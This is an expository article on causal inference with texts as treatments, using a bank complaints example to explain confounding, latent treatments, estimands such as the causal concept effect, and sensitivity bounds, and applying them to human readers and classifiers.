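# Text as treatment: causal inference about properties of texts, and its use in explaining language models

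## How a property of a text can be a cause

Text as treatment is a study design for causal questions about language. The cause is a text, or a property of a text such as its politeness, and the effect is whatever the text changes in its readers. The term "treatment" comes from medicine, where the cause is often a drug. Political scientists use the design to study whether negative advertising reduces voter turnout, and marketing researchers use it to study which product descriptions sell. More recently, researchers who study machine-learning models have used it to measure how much a model's prediction changes when a concept that a human would recognise is added to or removed from its input.

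A bank charges a customer a $35 fee by mistake. She could write, "Could you please look into the $35 fee on my May statement? Thank you for your help." Or she could write, "You took $35 from me in May. Fix it now." Her complaint might go to a clerk, who decides how soon to answer, or to a classifier, a program that turns the words of the complaint into an urgency score between 0 and 1. Does the polite version get a faster answer from the clerk, and does it get a lower score from the classifier? Both could be true, in which case politeness would speed up the answer in an office where a clerk decides and delay it in one that ranks complaints by the classifier's score. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) studied the first question on real complaints in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*.

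### The causal vocabulary

A customer's complaint to a clerk has two potential outcomes: the number of days she would wait for a reply if she wrote politely, Y(1), and the number if she wrote rudely, Y(0). The effect of politeness on her complaint is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because she sends only one version of the letter. Statisticians therefore estimate the average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], which is the mean of these differences over a population of complaints.

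The obvious estimate, the average wait after polite letters minus the average wait after rude ones, can be badly wrong. Suppose an office handled 200 complaints, as follows.

| Topic | Polite letters | Average wait | Rude letters | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen card | 20 | 4 days | 80 | 5 days |
| Disputed fee | 80 | 14 days | 20 | 15 days |
| All complaints | 100 | 12 days | 100 | 7 days |

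Within each topic, polite letters are answered one day sooner. Overall, though, polite letters are answered five days later, because people with stolen cards tend to be angry and the clerk deals with theft first. The topic is a confounder, a variable that influences both whether the text has the property and how the reader responds.

Analysts have two basic ways to remove the topic's influence. One is outcome regression, in which the analyst fits an outcome model that predicts the wait from the tone and the topic. The analyst then uses the model to predict the wait for all 200 complaints twice, once as if they were polite and once as if they were rude, and averages the differences. With Y for the wait, T for the tone and C for the topic, the estimate is E_C[E(Y | T=1, C) − E(Y | T=0, C)], which here is minus one day.

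Weighting models the writers' choice of tone instead of the clerk's response. The propensity score is the probability that a complaint is polite given its topic, which is 0.2 for stolen cards and 0.8 for fees. Each letter is weighted by the inverse of the probability of its tone, so a polite letter about a stolen card counts five times and a polite letter about a fee counts 1.25 times. The weighted averages are 9 days for polite letters and 10 for rude ones, so the estimated effect is again minus one day. The two methods agree because the example is tiny and both models are exactly right. On real data, outcome regression fails when the analyst misjudges what influences the clerk, and weighting fails when she misjudges who writes politely.

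Both methods depend on assumptions, which Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) set out in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a review of the field. The analyst must have measured every confounder. There must also be overlap, meaning that polite and rude letters both occur at every value of the topic. If every customer with a stolen card were rude, no data could show how the clerk treats a polite customer with a stolen card. Finally, each letter must have a single, stable potential outcome under each tone, an assumption known as consistency. This is difficult with texts because "polite" covers both a plain "please" and three lines of apology, and the clerk may not treat them alike. The clerk's queue is also a problem, because answering one letter sooner makes another wait longer, so one customer's tone affects another's outcome. A classifier that scores each letter separately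 has no queue and so avoids this second problem.

Randomization is the classic remedy for confounding. If a coin flip decided the tone of each letter, stolen cards and disputed fees would be about equally common among polite and rude customers, and the customers' other characteristics would be balanced too, measured or not. Randomization would also ensure overlap. Feder and colleagues point out that it would not ensure consistency, because one label could still cover different versions of the treatment.

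### Why the property comes only with the text

In a drug trial, a coin flip directly decides who gets the active ingredient, but a clerk can only receive politeness as part of a letter, which has many other properties. Of the two complaints about the $35 fee, the polite one is longer, asks the bank to look into the fee where the rude one demands a fix, and drops the word "now". If the clerk answers the polite letter a day sooner, he may be responding to the tone, the length or the modest request.

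Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call a property such as politeness a latent treatment, meaning one that an analyst can change only indirectly, by changing the text that carries it. The writer chooses the words of the text, the text determines its properties, and the properties affect the reader's response. To identify which texts have the property, the analyst needs a codebook function, a rule that marks each text as "present" or "absent". The rule can be applied by a person with written instructions or by a program that searches for "please". Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, give the example of candidates' biographies, where the rule might mark a candidate as a lawyer if the text contains "attorney" or "law school". They insist that no single codebook is correct, because the right one depends on the research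 question. Two analysts who use different rules for politeness are, strictly, studying different treatments.

Readers also see the rest of the text, including features no one has a rule for. Randomization therefore accomplishes less here than in medicine. If a researcher randomly assigns letters to clerks, the clerks who get polite letters will resemble those who get rude ones, but the letters themselves will still differ in length, topic and whatever else tends to accompany politeness. Fong and Grimmer conclude that randomly assigning texts is not enough to identify the effect of a latent treatment, and that the researcher needs further assumptions much like those of an observational study.

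Fong and Grimmer reject an analogy with causal mediation analysis in which the letter is the intervention and politeness is one of the routes by which it works. An ordinary mediator, such as a patient's blood pressure after taking a drug, is an intermediate outcome that varies from person to person. A letter's politeness depends only on the text and the codebook, so it is the same for every clerk who reads that letter. The standard definitions of direct and indirect effects would also require holding the letter fixed while switching off its politeness, which is impossible.

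Researchers nonetheless care far more about the property than about any particular text, since the effect of one letter about a $35 fee is of little interest by itself. Fong and Grimmer collected 51 articles with text-based treatments, published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019, and the treatment of interest was latent in all but one.

### The other roles a text can play

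Texts also enter causal studies in other ways, which are worth distinguishing because their methods differ. These are the possibilities in the complaints office.

| Role of the text | Question | Place of the text in the causal chain |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Does a polite letter get a faster answer? | The wording of the letter is the cause |
| Confounder | Do customers with a lawyer get faster answers? | The seriousness of the case, which the letter reveals, affects both the hiring of a lawyer and the speed |
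| Mediator | Does a notice that asks customers to stay civil speed up answers? | The notice changes the letters, and the letters change the speed |
| Outcome | Does training change how clerks reply? | The wording of the reply is the effect |

*Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) reviews the large literature on text as a confounder. One of its examples is the effect of an author's perceived gender on citations to a journal article. The article's topic may shape both what readers assume about the author and how often others cite the work, so the analyst estimates the topic from the article and adjusts for it. Adjusting for a confounder removes bias, but adjusting for a mediator, such as the letters in the study of the notice, would remove the effect that the notice has through them.

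When researchers estimate the effect of politeness from letters that customers happened to send, each letter contains both the treatment and the confounders. Its politeness is the treatment, and its topic, length and grammar are the confounders. Methods from the confounder literature are therefore useful, but using them here raises a problem that the lawyer study does not have. The full text determines whether a letter is polite, so if the analyst adjusts for all of it, the propensity score is 0 or 1 for every letter and overlap fails. She has to adjust for the other properties but not the politeness, although the same words convey both.

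### Where the approach came from

An early large study, Tan, Lee and Pang's *The effect of wording on message propagation* (2014), got around part of this problem by using naturally occurring pairs of texts. Twitter users often post the same link twice in different words. The two tweets in such a pair have the same author and nearly the same topic, so a difference in retweets is evidence about the effect of wording. To check the design, the researchers looked at 632,000 pairs whose tweets were identical except for spacing, where wording could not matter. Retweet counts were closest when the second tweet followed within 12 hours and the author had more than 5,000 followers, so they restricted the study to pairs that met both conditions. Further filtering left 11,404 pairs.

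Tweets with the verb "please", or with an explicit request to retweet, got more retweets than their partners. But the comparison tested one feature at a time, and the two tweets in a pair usually differed in several. The researchers had also discarded the half of the pairs with the most similar wording, then kept only those with the largest gaps in retweets. This selection helps to detect which features matter, but it makes the data poorly suited to estimating how much they matter for an ordinary tweet.

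The formal account came from political science. In *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, Fong and Grimmer (2016) proposed learning the treatments from the texts and the responses instead of fixing them in advance, and applied the idea to biographies of political candidates. Egami, Fong and colleagues then made the codebook function central in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, a 2018 preprint published in *Science Advances* in 2022. They also warned against using the same documents to find a property and to estimate its effect, and recommended splitting the sample.

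Pryzant and colleagues brought the question to computational linguistics, for cases where no experiment is possible. They studied complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that forwards complaints about financial products to the companies concerned. A program scored the politeness of each complaint, and the researchers compared how often the most polite quarter and the least polite quarter received a response within 15 days. Without any adjustment, they estimated that politeness raised the likelihood of a timely response by 3.0 percent. Adjusting for the product and the company increased the estimate to 4.0 percent. Their full method, which also adjusts for the text and tries to correct the politeness labels, increased it to 10.3 percent, with a standard error of 2.1.

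The threefold rise shows how much the estimate depends on what the analyst adjusts for. Nobody knows the true effect, so the last estimate isn't necessarily the best one. The numbers also don't apply to the agency's complaints in general, because the researchers matched each fast response to the most similar slow one. This made fast and slow responses equally common in the matched sample, whatever their share in the files.

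### The same question about a classifier

People who explain classifiers took up this problem because their existing tools did not answer it. One common approach reads off attention weights, numbers inside a neural network that govern how much each word contributes to the computation. Feder and colleagues object that such explanations can mislead, and that they concern single words when the user wants to know about something like tone. Other tools delete or alter pieces of the input and often produce text that no one would write. A classifier trained on past complaints may also have picked up any correlation in them. If angry customers in the training data mostly had stolen cards, rudeness may raise the urgency score even when the complaint is about a fee. Whether it does is a causal question about what the classifier's score would have been had the same complaint been polite. *Explaining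 Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) put this in statisticians' terms for image classifiers. It defined a concept's effect as the difference between the classifier's average output when an intervention makes the concept present and when it makes the concept absent, and noted that this is an average treatment effect.

An analyst can give a classifier both letters and observe both potential outcomes, because, unlike with a clerk, the first letter doesn't affect its response to the second. But somebody still has to write the second letter, a polite version of a rude complaint that is the same in every other way, and using a classifier doesn't make that any easier.

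In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took real complaint narratives from the same US agency's database and had language models rewrite each one in 36 styles, telling them to keep every fact. The styles were meant to suggest writers of different ages, education, social status and places. Three automated systems then chose a remedy for each version: nothing, a non-monetary step, or money. On 1,000 fresh complaints, the gaps between groups in how often they got money were all within half a percentage point. Wording mattered more for individual complaints, since two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6 to 6.3 percent of comparisons, depending on the system.

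These results don't isolate the effect of politeness, because the style changed grammar and vocabulary along with it. The style accounted for 37 percent of the variation in politeness among versions of a complaint, 58 percent of the variation in grammar and 73 percent in vocabulary. Some rewrites also changed the facts. Priest used two other language models to check for changes that could reasonably affect the remedy. One flagged 3.3 percent of the rewrites and the other 11.7 percent, but they seldom flagged the same ones, so the true rate is uncertain. When Priest set the flagged versions aside, most of the disagreement between decisions remained.

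## Defining the treatment for a human reader and for a classifier

Estimating the effect of politeness requires first defining what makes a letter polite. Researchers have defined it by the writer's intent, by the label a codebook function gives the text, and by the reader's perception. The choice of definition doesn't matter for the two letters about the $35 fee, but it does for a letter from another customer who paid the same fee: "Thank you for the surprise $35 fee in May. Please let me know when I can expect the next one." A codebook function that looks for "thank you" and "please" could label this letter polite, while a reader would probably find it sarcastic.

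### Intent, label and perception

Suppose an angry customer writes a sarcastic letter, intending to be rude. A codebook based on the words "please" and "thank you" labels the letter polite. One clerk notices the sarcasm, but another, in a hurry, takes the letter literally and sends her a schedule of fees. The letter is therefore rude by the writer's intent, polite by the codebook's label, and either rude or polite by perception, depending on the clerk.

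Pryzant and colleagues start from the writer. Their treatment is the property that the writer means to use, and they imagine someone telling writers to be polite or not to be. They write the effect as

E[Y; do(T=1)] − E[Y; do(T=0)],

where T is the writer's intent and Y is the reader's response. The notation do(T=1), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that somebody sets T to 1 from outside, whatever value it would otherwise have taken. The definition has the advantage of matching an experiment that one could run, at least in principle. A consumer group could tell half of its members to write politely and the other half to write bluntly.

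Clerks respond to letters, though, and never see the intention. Fong and Grimmer leave intent out of the definition because an author's intention can affect the outcome only by changing the text. To handle this problem, Pryzant and colleagues define another effect, in which the intervention changes the reader's perception of the letter instead of the writer's intent. They prove that the two effects are equal if the text contains everything that influences both the perception of politeness and the response, if overlap holds for the properties that readers perceive, and if readers perceive exactly what writers intended. The sarcastic letter violates the last condition.

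How often real texts violate the condition depends on the property. Pryzant and colleagues consider it reasonable for product reviews, because authors also indicate with stars whether their review is positive. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, consider it natural when the treatment is the presence of particular words, because readers will probably notice the words. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, also rely on it for the politeness of complaints, which is riskier because complaints have no star ratings and politeness has no fixed vocabulary.

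Fong and Grimmer do without the assumption, because they define the treatment as whatever the codebook function returns for the text. If a clerk misses the sarcasm, or understands politeness differently from the analyst, the label stays the same and only the interpretation of the effect changes. The drawback is that the estimated effect is that of the label the rule assigns, which may not match what clerks perceive. A rule that searches for "please" labels a sarcastic letter containing that word as polite, so if clerks resent sarcasm, the estimated benefit of politeness shrinks. An analyst who wants to know the effect of perceived politeness has to treat the label as a proxy label, an error-prone measurement of that perception.

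### What to hold fixed and what to average over

Two analysts who agree on the label can still disagree about what to estimate, because they must also specify what happens to a letter's other properties. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines an estimand as the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. Several estimands could be called "the effect of politeness".

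Neubrander and colleagues separate the effect of documents that have a property from the effect of the property itself. Let B stand for all the other properties of a letter that affect the reader. The effect of the documents is

E[Y(T=1, B=b) − Y(T=0, B=b′)],

where the other properties may change from b to b′ along with the tone. The effect of the property is

E[Y(T=1, B=b) − Y(T=0, B=b)],

where they stay the same. Measuring the effect of documents is easy. The researcher collects a pile of polite letters and a pile of rude ones, hands them out to clerks at random, and subtracts one average from the other. In the table of 200 letters in the previous section, polite letters waited five days longer than rude ones overall and one day less within each topic. A researcher who drew letters at random from those two piles would find an effect of documents of plus five days, and the effect of the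 property would be minus one. Both are causal effects. The plus five is the wrong answer for a customer who wonders how to word a complaint about a stolen card, but it is the right one for a manager who wants to know how much longer the polite pile will take.

The intervention on writers has the same ambiguity. In Pryzant and colleagues' causal diagram, intent is correlated with the other properties but does not cause them, so telling a customer to be polite changes only her tone. A real customer given this instruction would probably also write a longer letter and make a gentler request, so the effect of the instruction would include the effects of those changes.

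Fong and Grimmer define their estimand with the other properties held constant:

ATE = Σ_b (E[Y(T=1, B=b)] − E[Y(T=0, B=b)]) · Pr(B=b).

For each combination b of other properties, such as being short, being about a fee and having two spelling mistakes, the formula takes the average response to polite letters with those properties minus the average response to rude ones. It then weights the difference by Pr(B=b), the share of all letters, polite and rude, that have those properties. This share depends on which texts the researcher collected and how the texts reached readers. The analyst need not know which properties B contains. Fong and Grimmer assume only that such a list of properties exists and that overlap holds for every combination of them.

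Suppose politeness saves three days on a letter about a fee but no time on a letter about a stolen card, because the clerk opens stolen-card letters immediately anyway. Half of the 200 letters are about stolen cards and half are about fees, so the average effect is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5 days.

Gui and Veitch divide the text itself. One part depends only on the treatment, another on the treatment and the other properties together, and the rest only on the other properties. Written as X_T, X_TB and X_B, the parts of the polite complaint might be these:

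| Part | Depends on | In the polite letter |
|---|---|---|
| X_T | Tone alone | "Could you please", "Thank you for your help" |
| X_TB | Tone and topic together | The request to look into the fee, where a rude customer writes "You took $35 from me" |
| X_B | Topic alone | "$35", "my May statement" |

Their estimand is a version of what Pearl called the controlled direct effect, the effect of a cause along one path while the analyst holds the other paths still:

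CDE = E[ E(Y | X_TB, X_B, do(T=1)) − E(Y | X_TB, X_B, do(T=0)) | T=1 ].

The inner difference switches the tone but keeps X_TB and X_B as they are in a polite letter. For the polite complaint, it compares the whole letter with something like "Look into the $35 fee on my May statement", which drops the courtesies but adds no accusation. This effect is narrower than the one most customers would have in mind, because a customer who decides to be rude usually changes the accusation too. Gui and Veitch acknowledge that other formalizations are possible. They chose this one because they can estimate it from letters that customers happened to send, even though the full text always reveals whether a letter is polite.

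The outer expectation is conditioned on T=1, so it averages over polite letters only. Of the 100 polite letters in the table, 20 concern stolen cards and 80 concern fees. If the courtesies alone account for the savings of zero days on stolen cards and three days on fees, the average is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (−3), or minus 2.4 days. Fong and Grimmer's weights gave minus 1.5. The clerk and the letters are the same in both calculations, but minus 2.4 days is the average effect of courtesy for the customers who used it, and minus 1.5 is the average effect it would have across everyone who wrote.

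Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, share Fong and Grimmer's aim of estimating the effect of one property while holding the rest of the language fixed. They call this the isolated effect, and emphasize that the analyst can only approximate the rest of the language and that a poor approximation biases the estimate by leaving out variables that matter.

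### The causal concept effect

For classifiers, the corresponding estimand is the causal concept effect. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* defined it for images, but the formula works for texts without alteration:

CaCE(C, f) = E_g[f(X) | do(C=1)] − E_g[f(X) | do(C=0)].

Here f is the classifier, X is the text, f(X) is the urgency score, and C is the concept, in this case politeness. The process that turns concepts into a text, for example customers writing letters, is g. Because g supplies everything else in the letters, it has the same role as Pr(B=b) in Fong and Grimmer.

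The "do" removes confounding. The researchers showed this by training a classifier to sort images of a single red or green bar into horizontal and vertical. In one training set, 60 percent of horizontal bars and 40 percent of vertical bars were red. The classifier's average output for red images differed from its average for green images by 0.21, where the maximum is 1. When the researchers repainted each bar in the other colour without changing its position or width, the average change in output was 0.00. The classifier ignored colour, and the 0.21 arose because horizontal bars were more common among the red images than the green ones. In another training set, 99 percent of horizontal bars and 1 percent of vertical bars were red, and the classifier did use colour. Repainting changed the output by 0.58, but the difference between the averages for red and green images was 1.00.

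*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing explanations of language models, also uses the effect for a single text. In the simplest notation, this is f(x′) − f(x), where x is the original letter and x′ is the same letter with the concept changed. The average effect describes how the classifier treats politeness in general, while the individual effect can show how one customer's tone affected her score.

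### A classifier in the reader's place

If the letters go to the classifier f instead of to clerks, some of the assumptions become easy to satisfy, while others remain as difficult as before.

| Assumption | Clerks | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A reader's response depends only on the text that this reader received | Fails if answering one letter delays another | Holds if f keeps no memory between letters |
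| Which reader gets which text has nothing to do with how the reader would respond | Needs random assignment | Holds, because the analyst chooses the inputs |
| Two texts with the same label and the same relevant other properties get the same average response | Plausible for a short list of properties | Holds only if the list includes everything that moves the score |
| Every combination of other properties occurs with and without the treatment | Depends on what customers wrote | The analyst can write the missing letters |
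| The other properties are unrelated to the treatment, or do not matter | Random assignment does not ensure it | Choosing the inputs does not ensure it |
| Readers perceive what writers intended | Fails for sarcasm | Has no obvious meaning |

Independence between readers holds by construction only when the outcome is the score. If the analyst instead records a letter's place in a queue that the office sorts by score, one customer's tone again affects another's outcome. Independence also fails when a chat assistant processes both letters in the same conversation, which the analyst can avoid by starting a new conversation for each letter.

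Random assignment matters with clerks because clerks differ. If a manager gave the angry letters to her most patient clerk, the researcher would confuse the effect of rudeness with the effect of patience. A single classifier reads every letter, so differences between readers can't distort the comparison. This advantage disappears if the question is about a family of classifiers, such as all those the bank might have obtained by retraining from different random starting points. Each classifier is then a separate reader, and a study of one classifier has a sample size of one.

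The main advantage is still that f can score both versions of the same letter, so the analyst can subtract one score from the other. If f always returns the same number for the same text, that difference has no sampling error.

A language model that draws its words at random needs more care, because its answer to the same question can vary. If the analyst can see the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, she can use these instead of the answers themselves. Otherwise she can ask the same question many times. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Walk the Talk?*, which studies whether models' explanations match what influenced their answers. Because many repetitions are slow and expensive, they ask each question a limited number of times and use a statistical model to pool information across similar questions.

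The assumption that a label and a list of other properties determine the response is less plausible for a classifier than for a human reader. Clerks probably don't care whether a customer writes "on my May statement" or "on my statement for May", but a classifier is more likely to respond differently to the two. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model 919 medical exam questions that each described a patient. Changing the patient's gender in the wording changed the model's answer in 14.9 percent of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed it in 14.1 percent, and the difference between the two rates was within the range of chance. The first rate is therefore weak evidence that the model treats men and women differently, though gender may still have an effect. The result does show that B, for this model, includes choices of wording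 that no doctor would call relevant.

An analyst could satisfy the assumption trivially by letting B be the entire text, but overlap would then fail, as it does when she adjusts for the full text of customers' letters. Writing new letters doesn't help, because no one can write a rude letter with exactly the same words as a polite one.

The assumption about perception is harder to apply to a classifier. It turns the letter into lists of numbers and the numbers into a score, and nothing in those lists has to correspond to politeness. An analyst might train a second program to predict politeness from the numbers, but success would show only that they contain information about politeness, not that the score depends on it. She might also remove politeness from the numbers with LEACE, a method Neubrander and colleagues discuss, which deletes a chosen concept from a model's internal representation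 so that no linear predictor can recover it. But the resulting score would come from an altered classifier, and the bank uses the original. The codebook label avoids these difficulties because it depends only on the text.

### Which rewritten letter

The analyst can score any letter she likes, but she must still decide which one to compare with the original. Suppose f gives the rude complaint, "You took $35 from me in May. Fix it now", a score of 0.50. It gives a lightly edited version, "You took $35 from me in May. Please fix it now. Thank you", a score of 0.42. The letter that a polite customer would actually have written, "Could you please look into the $35 fee on my May statement? Thank you for your help", scores 0.30. Politeness has an effect of −0.08 by the first comparison and −0.20 by the second. No further experiment on f could determine which number is the effect of politeness,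 because the scores of both letters are already known.

The light edit comes close to the definition in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, which assumes that an intervention can change one concept and leave all the others alone. Matton and colleagues make the same assumption for language models. Their standard example, two candidates for a nursing job, fits the assumption well because one can change the candidates' ages without changing their genders. The CaCE paper warns that the assumption can fail when some concepts exclude one another. For example, one can't make a letter that opens with an insult polite without also removing the insult.

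Toker and colleagues build their comparison texts from a causal model of how a text comes about, with arrows between the concepts, and a language model turns the concepts into words. When they change a concept, every concept downstream of it changes too, while the random ingredients, such as the template and the persona of the supposed author, stay the same. In the complaints office, an arrow might run from politeness to the bluntness of the request. Changing the politeness would then also change "Fix it now" to "Could you look into", and the effect would be −0.20. An analyst who drew no such arrow would leave the request unchanged and get −0.08.

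The choice should depend on the question. If the bank wants to know whether f penalizes courteous words as such, the light edit is better. If it wants to know whether polite customers lose out under f, it needs letters that resemble what polite customers write, including their gentler requests. Fong and Grimmer's advice on human readers supports the broader comparison in some cases. They warn against adjusting for features that the treatment causes, such as the hostile tone of a negative campaign advertisement, which they count as part of the treatment. If a feature can occur only together with the treatment, they let the analyst either measure it separately or include it in the treatment's definition.

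Even if the analyst keeps the request fixed, consistency remains a problem because politeness can be worded in many ways. Yang and colleagues conclude that any such edit is a compound treatment, because it bundles the intended change with a particular wording. The effect of "politeness" therefore has no unique value until the analyst specifies which wordings count. They take a few ways to proceed from the literature on causal inference. The analyst can narrow the treatment until the remaining versions are interchangeable, for example by studying only the word "please". She can try many versions and show that the effect stays about the same. Or she can average over versions and state which ones she used, which is roughly their own approach. Their tests compare the average change caused by the edits with the average change caused by harmless paraphrases, and they state that this comparison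 does not measure the effect of the underlying variable itself.

### Which letters to average over

The causal concept effect is an average over a population of texts, and the classifier doesn't determine which population to use. Suppose that an analyst has fixed the rules for rewriting letters to a bank and knows the average scores for each topic. The analyst still has to choose a population, and the letters the bank receives in an ordinary year and those it receives in the month after a data breach are both reasonable choices.

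| Topic | Score if polite | Score if rude | Effect of politeness | Share in an ordinary year | Share after a data breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen card | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 20% | 80% |
| Disputed fee | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 80% | 20% |

In an ordinary year, the concept effect is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × (−0.20), or −0.14. After the breach it is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × (−0.20), or +0.04. Although f has not changed, an auditor using last year's letters would correctly report that it marks down polite customers, and one using this month's letters would correctly report that it slightly favours them.

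The problem also arises with human readers. Fong and Grimmer's estimand changes when Pr(B=b) does, as the comparison with Gui and Veitch's weights showed. But the analyst of a classifier can do more about it, because she has the difference in scores for every letter. She can publish the differences by topic, so that anyone interested in another mix of topics can recompute the average. A researcher who studies clerks has only noisy group averages, and may have too few polite letters about stolen cards to estimate an effect for that topic.

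A single average can also hide the effect entirely. If two thirds of the letters concerned stolen cards, the concept effect in the table would be zero, even though the tone changes the average score for both topics. Matton and colleagues avoid this by measuring the size of each change but not its direction. For each question and concept, they compare the probabilities of the model's answers before and after the edit using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They then average over the alternative values the concept could take.

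One of their examples asks GPT-3.5 which of two candidates is better qualified to be a nurse. When candidate A was a man and candidate B a woman, it chose A in 26 percent of 100 trials. After the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose A in 70 percent. The divergence between the two answer distributions is about 0.42 with natural logarithms, where zero would mean no change. The direction of the change depends on which candidate the question lists first, so the signed change would be a poor measure to average over many questions.

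Ignoring direction causes a problem, because almost any edit shifts a language model's probabilities slightly and these shifts no longer cancel out. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the divergence after an edit with the divergence after a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words. When an edit can go in two opposite directions, they also estimate a signed effect. On a task of guessing occupations from short biographies, this procedure detected a gender bias with a consistent direction.

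## Other properties that change with the treatment

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how politeness affects clerks when a letter's other properties are held constant, the estimand that Fong and Grimmer use. It would not be enough to collect 500 polite complaints and 500 rude ones, give each letter to a randomly chosen clerk, and compare the average waits, though this design would be enough in a drug trial.

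### What random assignment leaves unbalanced

The lottery balances the clerks across the piles, but the piles of letters still differ in length, topic and whatever else tends to go with politeness. Hiring 50,000 clerks instead of 1,000 would give the researcher a more precise estimate of the average response to each pile, but it would not make the piles more alike.

Computational linguists routinely set up such experiments when they build datasets, because they usually assign texts at random to annotators, who rate or label them. Lin and colleagues point out that random assignment removes confounding from outside the text but not from inside it. In one of their examples, funny film scripts also tend to be optimistic, so annotators may rate them differently partly because of the optimism.

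Fong and Grimmer need four assumptions to estimate the effect. First, each reader responds only to the text they received. Second, texts are assigned to readers without regard to how those readers would respond. Third, some list of other properties accounts for the rest of the average response, and each combination of those properties occurs both with and without the treatment. Fourth, the other properties either are independent of the treatment or do not affect the average response. Random assignment secures the second assumption but not the fourth, because which properties occur together depends on how people wrote the texts.

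The fourth assumption resembles a rule for regression, where an omitted variable causes bias only if it is correlated with the treatment and also affects the outcome. Fong and Grimmer prove that, if all four assumptions hold, the analyst can estimate the effect by subtracting the average response to texts without the property from the average response to texts with it. This estimate approaches the true effect as the sample grows, even if the analyst never identifies the other properties.

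### Three versions of a campaign study

Fong and Grimmer illustrate the result with invented numbers. A researcher randomly assigns people to see different campaign advertisements and records who votes. The treatment is negativity, meaning the advertisement attacks the opponent. The only other property that matters is whether the advertisement focuses on policy positions, which the researcher has not measured. Turnout is as follows:

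| | Not about policy | About policy |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement not negative | 40% | 50% |
| Advertisement negative | 35% | 39% |
| Effect of negativity | −5 points | −11 points |

(In their prose, Fong and Grimmer swap the labels of the two columns. Their table and their arithmetic agree with each other.)

Suppose first that 60 percent of negative advertisements and 60 percent of the others are about policy. The true effect is 0.4 × (−0.05) + 0.6 × (−0.11) = −0.086. Average turnout is 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.39 = 0.374 after negative advertisements and 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.460 after the others. The difference is also −0.086, so the researcher gets the right answer without knowing that policy matters.

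Now suppose that only a quarter of negative advertisements are about policy, compared with two thirds of the others. Suppose also that policy focus has no effect on turnout, which is 35 percent after any negative advertisement and 40 percent after any other. The difference in means then equals the true effect, −0.05, despite the imbalance.

The estimate is biased when the mix is uneven and policy focus affects turnout, as in the table. Half of all advertisements are now about policy, so the true effect is 0.5 × (−0.05) + 0.5 × (−0.11) = −0.08. But average turnout is 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.39 = 0.360 after negative advertisements and 0.333 × 0.40 + 0.667 × 0.50 = 0.467 after the others, a difference of −0.107. Although the researcher assigned every advertisement at random, the estimate is a third too large because negative advertisements are less often about policy, and policy advertisements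 lead to higher turnout.

### How strong an unmeasured property must be

A researcher who suspects such a problem can ask how bad it would have to be. VanderWeele and Arah (2011), in *Unmeasured Confounding for General Outcomes, Treatments, and Confounders*, give a simple formula for the case of one unmeasured yes-or-no property whose effect is the same with and without the treatment:

bias = δ × γ.

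Here δ is the share of treated texts that have the property minus the share of untreated texts that have it, and γ is the property's own effect on the response. The formula doesn't quite fit the advertisements, because policy focus adds 10 points to turnout when the advertisement is not negative and only 4 points when it is. With δ = 0.25 − 0.667 = −0.417, the formula gives a bias of −0.042 or −0.017, depending on which γ one uses. The actual bias of −0.027 lies in between. VanderWeele and Arah's general formula reproduces it by comparing each group's mix with the overall mix:

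0.04 × (0.25 − 0.50) − 0.10 × (0.667 − 0.50) = −0.027.

The simple formula is most useful in reverse, to calculate how large an effect an unmeasured property would need to have to account for an observed difference. VanderWeele and Arah apply it to a study in which 67 percent of heart patients felt relief after surgery and 36 percent after drugs. The study had already adjusted for 74 characteristics of the patients. An unmeasured trait that was 60 points more common among the surgical patients would have to raise the chance of relief by 52 points to account for the whole difference, which they think is unlikely. In the campaign study, a property 60 points rarer in negative advertisements would have to raise turnout by 18 points to produce the entire −0.107, far more than policy focus does in either row of the table.

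Fong and Grimmer's analysis of Donald Trump's tweets illustrates the formula. The polling company YouGov had asked people to rate the tweets on a scale from −200 to 200. Republicans rated tweets that attacked the media or Hillary Clinton 18.9 points lower than other tweets. One possible explanation is that these tweets used gloomier words. According to a word list, positive sentiment was 27 percentage points less common in them, and Republicans rated positive tweets 13.5 points higher. The product of these two differences is 3.6 points, which matches the change in the estimate, from −18.9 to −15.3, when Fong and Grimmer adjusted for sentiment. To explain away the remaining 15.3 points, another property distributed as unevenly as sentiment would have to change ratings by about 57 points, four times as much as sentiment does.

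Often the analyst can't name the missing property. For this situation, Lin and colleagues adapt a bound from the econometric literature:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D.

The first two terms come from the data. σ² is the average squared error of the outcome model, and ν² is the average squared weight that the estimator puts on a text, which grows when overlap is poor. The analyst has to guess the other two, which describe how much the missing properties would add to the prediction of the response (C_Y) and to the weights (C_D). Lin and colleagues divide the size of the estimate by σν to get the robustness value, which is how large the product of C_Y and C_D can be before the sign of the estimate is in doubt.

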